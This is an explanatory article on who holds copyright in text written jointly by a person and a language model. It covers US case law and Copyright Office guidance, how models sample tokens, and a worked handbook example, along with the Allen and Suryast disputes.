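# Who owns text written jointly by a person and a language model

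## What copyright protects and who might own a text written with a model

Copyright gives the author of a text, picture, piece of music or similar work the exclusive right to copy it, adapt it and sell copies. A language model is a computer program, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that produces text in reply to written instructions. Many people now write some passages themselves, have a model generate others, and edit until the transitions are no longer noticeable. The result is a mixed text, in which a person wrote some of the words and the model generated the rest.

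Copyright developed around human authors, so a text written partly by a language model raises the question of which words have an author at all. *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (Guadamuz, 2025) surveyed China, the United Kingdom and the United States and found an emerging consensus that output with no human creative contribution gets no copyright, while a work with sufficient human creative intervention may qualify. Most of the disagreement is about the authorship threshold, the amount and kind of human contribution a legal system requires, which varies by country. The concepts below come from United States law, and most countries share their outline but not their details.

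### Authors, owners and free material

Copyright exists from the moment an author records an original work in some lasting form, such as on paper or on a disk, and the author doesn't have to apply for it. The U.S. Copyright Office's introductory circular, *Copyright Basics*, lists what the owner controls: reproducing the work, preparing new works based on it, distributing copies, and performing or displaying it in public. For most works, these rights last for the author's life plus seventy years.

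Copyright law requires a work to be "original", which means only that the author made it independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. The congressional committee behind the 1976 Copyright Act ruled out any requirement of novelty, ingenuity or aesthetic merit, and counted directories and instructional works as literary works. Its notes are reprinted in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*. The U.S. Copyright Office's report on whether AI output can have copyright, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), cites the Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service*, which rejected the theory that effort alone, or "sweat of the brow", is enough but added that even slight creativity will do. A person who types a plain, clumsy paragraph about invoices therefore has a copyright in it. Spending ten hours prompting a model does not by itself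 give someone a copyright in the output.

Copyright protects expression. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes ideas, systems, methods, principles and discoveries, however an author explains them. Someone who learns a bookkeeping method from a manual may use the method, teach it and write a rival manual, but may not copy the original manual's sentences. Copyright also does not protect titles, short phrases or bare lists of ingredients.

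The author is whoever created the expression, and the owner is whoever holds the rights now. At the start they are usually the same person. The main exception is a "work made for hire", where an employee writes something as part of the job and the law treats the employer as the author. An owner can later transfer the copyright to somebody else through an assignment, which must be in writing and signed by the owner. A licence permits a use while the owner keeps the copyright, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't need to be in writing. Someone who buys a book owns that copy but receives neither the copyright nor a licence.

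Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to separate authorship from ownership. Stanford's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) recounts that his application to register a picture named an AI system, the Creativity Machine, as sole author and Thaler as owner. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal under the human authorship requirement, the rule that copyright arises only in expression created by a human. Because the picture had no author in the legal sense, it had no copyright that Thaler could own.

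Material that no one holds copyright in is in the public domain. The University of Minnesota Libraries' *Copyright basics* explains that anyone may use such material for any purpose without permission. Old books enter the public domain when their copyright expires, and a text that never had an author is in it from the start.

Copyright law has long had categories for writing that combines free and protected material. A derivative work adapts an earlier one, as a translation or an abridgement does. A compilation gathers existing material, as an anthology does. In both cases the new copyright covers only what the later author added, and the older material keeps whatever status it had. The editor of an annotated *Pride and Prejudice* owns the notes but not Austen's text. An anthologist who chooses and orders forty old poems creatively may own that selection and arrangement, though each poem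 stays free to copy. A text written with a model may similarly combine protected and free material.

### How a model turns a prompt into text

A user gives the model a prompt, which is the instructions plus any material to work on, and the text that comes back is the output. The program builds the output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how each token is chosen. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing exp(score/T) for each token by the sum of exp(score/T) over all the tokens, where T is a setting called temperature. In the paper's toy example, four candidate tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 get probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142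 and 0.019 when T is 1. The program usually picks the token by drawing a pseudo-random number, so the most probable token in this example is picked about 64 times in a hundred. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation. Barolo (2026) gives a more natural example in *From Tokens To Agents*. After "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", and each of these leads towards a different sentence.

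The same prompt can therefore produce different text each time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of just twenty tokens, and one early difference changes the odds for everything after it. Users can sometimes reduce the variation. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of the most likely token in the toy example to 0.869, while raising T to 2 cuts it to 0.453. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the pseudo-random sequence, can make a run repeatable on a machine under the user's full control. This may not work on commercial services, because they process many customers' requests together and the mix can slightly change the arithmetic. Some services have also withdrawn these controls. Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature the user sets, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

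This machinery matters to lawyers because authorship in American law depends on a person's control over the expression. The U.S. Copyright Office noted that identical prompts can produce different outputs and treated this as a sign that users lack such control. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A user who fixed the seed might get the same paragraph every time without having chosen its words. A wildlife photographer cannot predict which animal will step into the frame, but can still be the picture's author. The Office conceded this point, writing that the degree of control matters rather than the predictability of the result.

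### Four candidates

The rights in a model's output might belong to the user, the company that developed the model, the writers whose texts trained it, or nobody. The model itself cannot own them, because copyright law requires a human author. *The question of AI authorship* (Duman, van Heerden and Bas, 2026) also reports a consensus among publishers against crediting a model as author, since nobody can hold it responsible for the work.

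The argument for the user as author starts with photography. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), the defendant argued that a photograph was the product of a machine and had no author. The Supreme Court disagreed, citing the photographer's choice of pose, costume and draperies and the expression he evoked in the sitter. Someone who plans a text, words a prompt carefully and keeps the one answer in ten that works is rather like that photographer. But the user is also like a patron commissioning an artist, and patrons' claims to authorship tend to fail. When the Community for Creative Non-Violence, a nonprofit, commissioned a sculpture and then claimed a share in its authorship, an appeals court held that detailed suggestions and directions were only unprotectable ideas. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) applies the same reasoning to prompts, arguing that even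 a prompt elaborate enough to have its own copyright would give its writer no rights in the output.

The case for the developer is that it built the model, without which none of the sentences would exist. Thaler similarly argued that making the Creativity Machine amounted to making the picture, but the court held that he had waived this argument, as Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI 'Author' Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025) reports. In *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules*, the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman therefore reads the decision as leaving open whether a person who both made and used an AI system can be the author. A company like OpenAI is less closely connected to the text than Thaler was to his picture, because its engineers never saw the user's prompt. The developer contributes more than a typewriter manufacturer,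 to which it is sometimes compared, because a typewriter supplies no words. The developer's work sets the probability of every word, but no engineer chose the ones that came out.

The writers of the training texts can say that the model's odds for each next word came from their work. Barolo notes that Dolma, one of the few training collections open to inspection, holds three trillion tokens, most of them from web pages. Copyright gives these writers little claim to the output, because it does not cover style or facts. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that an output infringes only if it is "substantially similar" to protected parts of a particular work. Models do sometimes memorise passages and reproduce them. The original writer keeps the copyright in such a passage wherever it appears, but this gives them no claim to output in general. The Fordham law professor Joseph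 Fishman warned in an interview with Williamson (2026), in *AI and Copyright*, that a user who publishes such a passage can be liable even without knowing it was copied. Whether developers may train on books without permission is a separate dispute about copying that happens before any user types a prompt.

If no human created the expression, no copyright arises and the output is in the public domain. American courts denied copyright to non-human sources long before language models, in one case over messages that supposedly came from spiritual beings and in another over photographs that a monkey took. Fishman writes that when an AI tool generates a work entirely, "in most scenarios, nobody owns the final product." One objection is that a person who spends a week prompting a model to produce a good chapter then has no remedy when a stranger copies it. *Large Language Models as Search Engines*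 (2025) adds that courts took several decades to accept photographers as authors, and that the same reasoning may one day extend to people who write prompts. That may happen, but the photographer in *Sarony* won because the picture showed his particular choices, and the passage of time will not make a prompt writer's choices show in the output.

Different answers can apply to different parts of the same text. One page can contain a paragraph that the user owns, a paragraph that nobody owns, and a sentence owned by the novelist who wrote it. In the United States, who owns each part depends on whether a person determined enough of its expression.

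### When the provider says the user owns it

Many users first encounter the ownership question in a provider's terms of service. OpenAI's terms grant the user "ownership of the output", but this settles ownership only between the user and OpenAI, because a contract binds only the parties who agreed to it. A copyright can be enforced against other people too, but a company cannot assign one that never came into existence.

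*Large Language Models as Search Engines* illustrates the gap with a cookbook. A user asks a model for many recipes, collects the answers and sells them as a book. OpenAI has no complaint, but if American law gives copyright only to what humans produce, the user cannot stop a third party from copying the contents and selling them too.

The example holds for the generated prose inside each recipe, but not for everything in the book. The ingredient lists would be free to copy even if a chef had typed every one of them. And if the user showed some creativity in choosing and ordering the recipes, that selection and arrangement may have its own copyright, so reprinting the entire book would be riskier than copying one recipe. When a provider says the user owns the text, that covers only the provider's own claims. Copyright protection limits everyone else's freedom to copy, and a user can have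 either one without the other.

### The handbook

The discussion from here on uses one example, a 10,000-word handbook that a person produced with the help of a language model. The words came about in four ways.

| How the passage came about | Words |
|---|---|
| The person typed it | 4,000 |
| The model generated it and the person kept it unchanged | 3,000 |
| The model generated it and the person then heavily rewrote it | 2,000 |
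| The person typed it and the model then rephrased it | 1,000 |

The person's and the model's shares of the handbook depend on what one counts. Each wrote the first draft of 5,000 words, but the person was the last to work on passages totalling 6,000 words, and the model on the other 4,000. Neither count is a legal test, and a reader with only the finished handbook could not make either one.

The 4,000 typed words are ordinary human writing. Ownership of the 3,000 unchanged words depends on how much a prompt counts toward authorship. The 2,000 rewritten words resemble a new edition of a public-domain book, in which the reviser may own the revisions but not the underlying text. The person's own expression may survive in the 1,000 rephrased words, even though the person did not type those sentences. Later sections cover each kind of text country by country.

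## Which parts of a mixed text are protected in the United States

American law treats a mixed text passage by passage and gives the person rights only in what they contributed. The courts have set one firm rule, that an author must be human. The U.S. Copyright Office, which registers copyrights, has created categories for applying that rule to works that a person and a machine both shaped.

### What Thaler v. Perlmutter decided

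In May 2019 Thaler tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, which he described on the form as "Created autonomously by machine". The Office refused, and when he asked it to reconsider, he twice confirmed that the picture lacked traditional human authorship. He did not raise his own role until the case was in court, which was too late, so the appeals judges considered only whether a machine can be an author.

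The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the court, in an opinion by Judge Millett, inferred the meaning from the surrounding provisions. A copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, so an author must be able to own property. Its term depends on when the author dies, and certain rights pass to a widow, widower, children or grandchildren. A transfer needs the owner's signature, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools that somebody owns and repairs. The court argued that these provisions, taken together, make sense only if authors are human. It conceded that no single provision proves this, since many authors have no children, and married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books that the law forbade them to own.

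Thaler replied that companies count as authors of works made for hire. The court answered that under the Act an employer is only "considered the author". It read those words as passing a human's authorship on to the employer, so a human must still create the work first.

The judges also relied on history. The Copyright Office adopted its human authorship requirement in 1973, and the court inferred that Congress accepted this meaning of "author" when it passed the current Act in 1976. In 1978, a commission that Congress had set up to study new technology reported that a computer, like a camera or a typewriter, does only what a person directs it to do. This history is good evidence that Congress did not regard computers as authors, but much weaker evidence about the person using a language model, because the model makes many choices that its user never directed.

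The court left that person's position open. It stressed that the human authorship requirement does not prevent copyright in work made with AI assistance, and it acknowledged disagreements about how much the AI may contribute. The court called those disagreements "neither here nor there" because Thaler had named the machine as sole author. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). This leaves the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning. The handbook's author would never name the model as author, so *Thaler* settles very little about the 10,000 words.

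### The test as a procedure

The Copyright Office's report of January 2025 gives the most detailed official answer to the open question. Courts need not follow this guidance. Privacy World's *Copyright Office Copyrighting AI Generated Works Requires Sufficient Human Control* (2025) connects this to *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that moved the power to interpret statutes from agencies to judges. But American authors generally have to register with the Office before they can sue, so its view has practical force even where no court has adopted it.

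Someone can apply the Office's categories to a text in this order:

1. Ask who composed the words of the passage. If a person did, and the model only helped with ideas or corrections, the person has copyright in the passage.
2. If the model generated the words, ask what the person gave it. Instructions alone earn the person no copyright in the output.
3. If the person gave the model prose of their own, compare that prose with the output. The person has copyright in whatever expression of theirs is still recognisable.
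4. Check what the person changed afterwards. Changes that are at least slightly creative have copyright, but the generated text underneath does not.
5. Look at the text as a whole. A creative choice and ordering of passages can have its own copyright, even if the passages have none.

One passage can go through several of these steps. A person might give the model a draft, get back a new version and then rewrite half of it.

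### Assistance and prompts

A writer who uses a model as an assisting tool keeps full copyright, because the writer still makes the expressive choices. The Copyright Office's 2023 guidance on registering works with AI material compares such uses to editing a picture in Photoshop or playing a guitar through an effects pedal (excerpted in Townsend Gard and Mgbojikwe, 2025, *The Copyright Office and the First Two AI Reports*). The Authors Guild's *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of AI Report* lists outlines, research and brainstorming as examples for writers. A novelist who asks a model for a plot outline and then writes the chapters herself owns the chapters, but not any summary of the plot that she pastes in from the model.

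It is harder to tell which parts are protected when a writer uses AI for line editing. Writer Beware's *Generative AI and Copyrightability* (2025) notes that uses in which the AI makes expressive choices need further analysis. A sentence remains the writer's own after she accepts a corrected verb, but accepting a "smoother" version may replace her wording with the model's. Many writing programs offer both kinds of change through the same button.

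In the Copyright Office's view, output from prompts alone has no copyright. In its 2023 example, a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of William Shakespeare. The user can expect a poem on that subject in roughly that style, but the model determines the rhyme scheme, the structure and the words of each line, which are the parts that copyright protects. The Office compared the prompt to a client's instructions to a commissioned artist.

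Adding detail to the prompt does not make the output protectable. Suppose a person asks for eighty witty words on late invoices, ending with a joke about a stapler. The subject, the length and the idea for the joke are unprotectable, and the model still determines the wording. Asking ten times and keeping the best answer does not help either, because choosing a single output is not itself a creative act, according to the summary of the Copyright Office's position in Jones Day's *Copyrightability of AI Outputs* (2025). Jason Allen is challenging the Office's view of prompts in court over an image he made with an AI system.

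A prompt can, however, contain finished prose. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) points out that a sufficiently detailed and creative prompt may itself be a literary work. Its writer can stop others from copying it. If sentences from the prompt reappear in the output, the writer has a claim to those too, because they are expressive input.

### The writer's own text as input

The Copyright Office treats expressive input, meaning a person's own work given to the model, more generously than instructions. If that work is perceptible in the output, the person has copyright in that part. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* explains that this is because someone who starts from their own work can foresee a "limited range of specific expressive output", while someone who only gives instructions cannot.

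The Copyright Office's main example is a picture, *Rose Enigma*. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with rosebuds by hand and had an AI system turn the drawing into a realistic image. Kashtanova's copyright covers the outline of the mask, the position of its features and the arrangement of the stems, because these parts of the drawing are still visible in the image. It does not cover the three-dimensional rendering or the lighting, which the system added.

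*Generative AI and the Copyright Office* (George and Bjorklund, 2025) describes a user who uploads a first-person story and asks for it in the third person. In an invented example, the story includes the sentence "I counted the receipts twice, because I trusted neither the till nor my uncle." The model might return "She counted the receipts twice, because she trusted neither the till nor her uncle." Only the pronouns differ, and the writer's expression plainly remains. But the model might instead return "Doubting both the equipment and her relatives, she repeated the count." This version roughly keeps the events and the joke about the uncle, but little of the wording. The writer's claim to it is far weaker, although the request was the same.

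According to HHR Art Law, the Copyright Office describes the protection as similar in scope to that of a derivative work and says it does not cover the AI-generated elements on their own. In fiction, the surviving expression can include more than sentences. The Authors Guild gives the example of a story in which a chatbot changes two of the characters. The writer still owns the original and can stop others from using the elements that carried over, which might include a detailed sequence of scenes. An instructional text has less protected material to carry over because copyright does not protect its facts and methods.

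### Editing the output

People often use a model to write a first draft and then edit it themselves. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that such editing can create copyright if it meets the ordinary standard of originality, which the Office judges case by case. The copyright covers only the human changes.

Suppose a model generates the sentence "Small businesses should keep accurate records of all transactions." Changing "all" to "their" adds nothing that copyright protects. If a person instead replaces the sentence with "Write it down before you leave the shop, because by Friday you will swear the plumber cost half as much", they own the new sentence, but anyone can still use the model's original. Most editing falls between these two cases, as when a person keeps half of a sentence and rewrites the rest, and the Copyright Office has given no percentage or word count for how much change is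 enough.

Including generated material in a text does not weaken the copyright in the human-written parts. The Authors Guild gives the example of a twenty-line poem to which the poet adds two generated lines. Anyone may copy those two lines, but reprinting the whole poem is infringement unless it qualifies as fair use, the American exception for uses such as criticism and quotation. A court would set the two lines aside, as it would any public-domain quotation, and compare the rest of the poem with the copy. The same reasoning applies to a book in which a model generated two of the ten chapters.

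### Two books that no human was said to have written

A person can hold copyright in the arrangement of a text without having written any of its words. The leading decision, from 1997, concerned *The Urantia Book*, a collection of questions that people put to spiritual beings and the answers they supposedly received. According to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *The Case of Celestial Copyright* (2014), the Urantia Foundation registered the book in 1956, and Kristen Maaherra began distributing it on computer disks in 1990. When the case reached the Ninth Circuit appeals court, Judge Schroeder wrote that both sides believed celestial beings were the authors and "mere mortals" had only transcribed, compiled and collected the text.

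Maaherra conceded that she had copied the book, but argued that the text came from spirits and so contained no human creativity, a defence the lower court quoted in *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra*. The Ninth Circuit agreed that copyright law was not meant to protect the creations of divine beings. But it upheld the copyright because the people who first compiled, selected, coordinated and arranged the teachings had done so creatively, as the Urantia Foundation's *Foundation Wins Copyright Appeal* reports. The court credited them for choosing and formulating the questions, because this had shaped the book's structure.

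Much like a person prompting a model, the people who questioned the spirits received text they had not composed and put it in order. The court credited their questions with helping to structure the book, but did not treat the questioners as authors of the answers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) also reads the decision narrowly, as protecting only the "human selection and arrangement of the revelations."

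The Office reached a similar result for *AI Machinations: Tangled Webs and Typed Words*, a novel Elisa Shupe wrote with extensive use of ChatGPT. She applied to register the book in October 2023, hoping to overturn the Office's policy on machine-generated material. The Office refused within a week, according to Ars Technica's *Author granted copyright over book with AI-generated text*, and changed its decision after she appealed. The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* dates the appeal to January 2024 and the registration to April. The registration covers only how Shupe selected, coordinated and arranged the generated passages, and gives her no rights in their wording.

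Shupe obtained a registration without overturning the Copyright Office's policy. The decision shows that the Office will accept a book-length text as an arrangement of generated passages. Because registration doesn't involve a dispute with a copier, the decision leaves open how a court would treat someone who copied the book.

### How little a right in the arrangement stops

A right in selection and arrangement covers a book as a whole but does not extend to each sentence in it. Similarly, someone who compiles an anthology of old poems gains no rights in the individual poems. *(Hu)Man VS. Machine* (2026) quotes the U.S. Copyright Office's statement that selection, coordination and arrangement may "provide protection for the output as a whole".

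In *Feist*, which concerned a telephone directory, the Supreme Court called copyright in a factual compilation "thin". A competitor may copy the facts as long as the new work does not use the same selection and arrangement. Compilations of generated text are closely comparable, since the compiler again owns the selection and arrangement but not the contents.

For a novel like Shupe's, the right would stop someone from selling the complete book under a new cover. It would not stop a reader from posting a generated paragraph, and it probably would not stop someone from building a different story around a few dozen scattered paragraphs. Cases are harder when someone copies most of the passages in nearly the same order. A court would then have to ignore the wording and decide how much of the creative selection and arrangement survived.

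The arrangement must also be creative. The directory in *Feist* was not protected because listing names alphabetically is an obvious choice. Similarly, if an instructional chapter explains the steps of a process in the order they occur, that order is part of the method, which copyright does not protect. An author who groups the same advice around common mistakes, or mixes it with anecdotes in an unusual order, has a better claim.

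### Sorting the handbook

Applied to the handbook, the procedure gives these results.

| How the passage came about | Words | What the person has copyright in | What a copier may take |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person typed it | 4,000 | The wording | The facts, ideas and methods |
| The model generated it and the person kept it unchanged | 3,000 | None of the wording | Any sentence, word for word |
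| The model generated it and the person then heavily rewrote it | 2,000 | The creative changes | Generated wording that survived the rewriting |
| The person typed it and the model then rephrased it | 1,000 | The original draft, and whatever expression of it survives | Wording that the model added |

The table is based on the assumption that the model wrote the 3,000 unchanged words from instructions alone. In that case, a rival publisher could print all of them without asking or paying, with two exceptions. If the model reproduced a passage from somebody else's book, that writer's copyright still applies. And a publisher who took all the generated passages in their original order might also copy a creative arrangement, if the handbook has one.

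The freedom to copy is less useful than it seems for the 2,000 rewritten words. The model's first version has no copyright, but the copier usually never sees it. In the finished handbook, only phrases and half-sentences of it remain, mixed in with the person's changes. A copier could take those fragments but would have trouble picking them out, and copying a whole page would almost certainly take protected changes too.

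Protection for the 1,000 rephrased words depends on how much the model changed the draft. The person had copyright in the draft as soon as it was typed and saved, and the rephrasing did not remove it. If the model only tidied the grammar, anyone who copies the published passage also copies the draft. If the model replaced nearly every sentence, someone could copy most of the passage without infringing the person's copyright, even though the person had worked out everything in it. A person can therefore end up with stronger rights by rewriting a model's text than by having a model rewrite theirs.

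The handbook has 4,000 words that are clearly protected and 3,000 that are clearly free to copy on the Copyright Office's view. The status of the other 3,000 depends on comparing drafts. Copying the entire handbook would be infringement either way, because it would include the 4,000 words the person typed. Someone who wants to copy only a chapter has to know whether the person or the model wrote it. The Authors Guild warns that there is no good way to distinguish human from generated text sentence by sentence, and that authors may not remember which sentences they wrote.

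### The charge that the Office applies a blanket rule

The Copyright Office promises to judge human contributions case by case, but critics object that it decides the most common case in advance. In its report, the Office concludes that authorship "must be analyzed on a case-by-case basis", and its next conclusion is that prompts alone do not provide sufficient control. If no prompt can be enough, the Office has nothing to examine when someone has only prompted, however long they worked or however closely the output follows their instructions.

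The objection is stronger when applied to the Office's distinction between prompting and editing. The Office accepts that when a user selects a region of an image and regenerates it with a new prompt, the result may have copyright, depending on the case. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a website that follows AI copyright disputes, welcomed this but argued that selecting and adapting in this way cannot be separated from repeated prompting. Text tools raise the same problem. A writer can control where a change goes either by highlighting a paragraph and asking for a drier version or by typing "make the third paragraph drier" into a chat window. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI Generated Works* adds that the Office never fully explains why highly detailed prompts and extensive refinement would still give the user too little influence.

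The Copyright Office replies that its conclusion about prompts describes current systems and is not a permanent rule. Law360's *AI Art Needs Human Input For Copyrights, Gov't Report Says* quotes the Office's explanation that detailed prompts may contain the expression a user wants, but "at present they do not control how the AI system processes them". The Office accepts that better control could call for a different conclusion, and the Library of Congress' *Inside the Copyright Office’s Report, Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) confirms that it will keep monitoring the technology. The closing words of the Office's report are also milder than its summary, stating that prompts alone are "unlikely" to be enough at this stage.

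This answers part of the charge, because an agency can make a general finding about a technology and still examine edits, inputs and arrangements individually, as the Copyright Office did with Shupe's novel. But a finding about how systems usually behave doesn't establish how a particular text was made. The Office illustrated the gap between prompt and output with a picture of a cat in a dressing gown, in which the system had supplied the breed, the pose and a human hand. A prompt that dictates a paragraph's argument, order, images and key phrases leaves much less for a model to add. The Office would be applying a blanket rule if it refused to register such a paragraph without comparing it with the prompt.

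## Whether prompts can make a person the author

No American court has yet decided whether a person can become the author of a model's output by writing prompts. The first ruling will probably come in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, which is before the federal court in Colorado and concerns a picture. A second case, *Suryast v. Perlmutter*, began in California in May 2026 and concerns a photograph that an AI system repainted. Both matter to writers because the Copyright Office takes the same view of prompts for pictures and for text.

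### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney, a program that generates images from written descriptions. In 2022 the picture won first place in the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair. "I won, and I didn't break any rules," he said at the time (Hake and Robertson, *Testing the Limits of Copyright Protection for A.I.-Generated Art*, 2024).

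That September he applied to register the picture, naming himself as sole author and not mentioning Midjourney. The Copyright Office learned from news coverage that he had used the program and asked what he had done. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) summarises his answers. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned a grid of four images. He then picked one, had the program generate four variations of it, and accepted one of those. Finally he retouched the image in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The work took him more than 100 hours, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

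Two of Allen's decisions have weakened his case. He refused to show the Office his prompts, saying that this would be like explaining a magic trick, and listed only the kinds of details they covered, such as subject, tone, colours and era. He also refused to disclaim the generated image, that is, to exclude it from his claim. The examiner saw new creative authorship in Allen's own edits and was willing to consider registering those, but Allen wanted to register the whole picture. The Office turned him down and rejected two requests for reconsideration, and he sued it in September 2024.

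### Low bars and commissioned work

In August 2025 Allen moved for summary judgment, asking the judge to decide the case without a trial. He relied first on *Feist*'s rule that even slight creativity is enough. His lawyers added that nobody could call the picture "garden variety" when it had "literally won a state art competition", as IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports.

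This argument does not answer the Office's objection. The Office found that the creativity in the generated image was not Allen's, not that the image lacked creativity. A low standard for creativity does not help someone who did not originate the work, and neither does the effort behind 624 prompts, because *Feist* gives effort no weight.

The Office's position on origin relies on cases about people who commission work. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman told programmers what tasks a program should perform and how it should sort data, and the court held that she was not an author. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a builder gave a drafting firm a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings, and he was not an author either. Allen likewise described what he wanted and approved a result.

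Critics reply that a program is not an independent artist. Mondaq's *Dr Thaler Is Right in Part* objects that the Office treats "AI-generated" as if it meant "AI-authored", although most users direct and refine the output. The situations do differ in that the programmers still have a copyright when a client loses a case like *S.O.S.*, whereas nobody has one when Allen loses. But the courts in the client cases asked what the client had contributed, and a general description does not become expression merely because no one else could be the author.

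### The comparison with photography

Allen's better argument relies on *Sarony*, in which a photographer won because of how he had posed and lit his sitter, Oscar Wilde. Allen's lawyers read the decision as basing authorship on a person's creative choices, whatever machine carried them out. According to *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025), they added that courts have never denied photographers copyright for lacking "sufficient control" over the result.

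The U.S. Copyright Office agrees that an author can use a machine and need not make the work by hand, but it says Sarony's choices were specific and visible in the photograph. Allen told the Office only that his prompts covered categories such as "tone" and "composition". His court complaint is more specific, describing prompts for women in Victorian dresses singing on a stage, each wearing a space helmet, with an audience and a window onto the world outside. Even these details leave the number of figures, their poses and the lighting to Midjourney.

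Photographers do lack control over much of what their pictures show, but they also get no rights in those parts. *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013) concerned a photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback. The appeals court held that the photographer's copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes or the church behind them. If courts treated prompting like photography, Allen would have rights only in the parts of the image that reflect his own choices. The Office already offers people who use AI something close to this. But Allen could fairly complain that the Office does not ask photographers to disclaim the parts of their pictures they did not create, such as a church in the background.

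### Chance and repeated attempts

Allen also argues that the law has long protected lucky accidents. In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), which concerned engravings of old paintings, the court remarked that if a clap of thunder made an engraver's hand slip, the engraver could adopt the resulting variation and copyright it. Allen says he similarly adopted what Midjourney produced.

The Office replies that the engraver's slip came from the engraver's own hand. A person can adopt their own accident, but approving someone else's work does not make them its author. Allen's lawyers conceded a similar point when they wrote that choosing a shell on a beach may not make a person its owner. The Office's 2025 report calls the idea that approval makes someone an author "authorship by adoption", and compares repeated prompting to rolling dice. The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on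 Artificial Intelligence* quotes the report's conclusion that the final output reflects "the user's acceptance of the AI system's interpretation".

As evidence, the Office showed the court what Midjourney produces from a single prompt. "Celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped jugs that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. A request for a happy white bunny with "low ears" produced several bunnies with high ears and one with an ear missing. The Office says this randomness only indicates how much of the expression came from the program and does not itself rule out copyright.

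That is a sensible use of the evidence, but a three-word prompt reveals little about a prompt that someone has refined 624 times. The proper test would be to run Allen's final prompt again and see what stays the same, but that was impossible because he refused to disclose it. The Office argues that the wording wouldn't matter, because any description of such a complex image leaves out major elements.

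### What the Colorado court can decide

The last brief by Allen that the Artificial Inventor Project lists was filed on 27 February 2026. The project is a website that collects the filings in his case and Thaler's. Allen's case is before Judge William J. Martinez, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. Romano Law still treated it as undecided in July, and no ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

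The ruling may settle less than either side hopes. Allen sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to law. The judge will look only at the evidence the Office had. He must decide for himself what "author" means in the Copyright Act, but the Office argues that he should defer to its factual findings, including that prompts gave Allen little control over Midjourney.

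Allen could also lose because of the disclaimer alone. If more than a trivial part of the image came from Midjourney, the Office could require him to exclude that part, and the judge would not need to decide whether a better prompt might ever make someone the author. The Office says that if Allen wins, the court can send the application back for another look but cannot order registration.

IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025) describes a brief by academics in the *Thaler* case that called the Office's human authorship guidelines unworkable. It said that no American case had granted copyright in an AI-generated work despite substantial human contributions, and gave Allen's 600 prompts as an example. But the Office had rejected those prompts, and no court had yet ruled on them. The Office also says it has registered thousands of works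 made using AI, with the claim limited to the human contribution.

### Suryast in three countries

Ankit Sahni, an intellectual property lawyer in New Delhi, gave an AI painting program called RAGHAV his own photograph of a sunset, a copy of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and a number setting how strongly to apply the painting's style. He named the resulting image *Suryast* and tried to register it in three countries, describing these efforts as "legal test cases".

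| Country | What happened |
|---|---|
| India | The copyright office registered the image with RAGHAV as co-author and later issued a withdrawal notice, but the entry stayed on the public register |
| Canada | An automated system registered it on 1 December 2021 with Sahni and RAGHAV as authors; a legal clinic is asking the Federal Court to delete the entry |
| United States | The Copyright Office refused it repeatedly; Sahni's side sued on 8 May 2026 |

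The Canadian registration is weak evidence that Canada officially recognizes an AI as an author, though it has attracted international attention as such. The Canadian office issues certificates instantly, does not check who wrote a work, and never sees the work, according to CIPPIC's *Memorandum of Fact and Law of the Applicant*. CIPPIC, the University of Ottawa clinic challenging the registration, sued partly because Canadian law presumes that a registered work has copyright, so anyone who disputes the registration has to prove otherwise.

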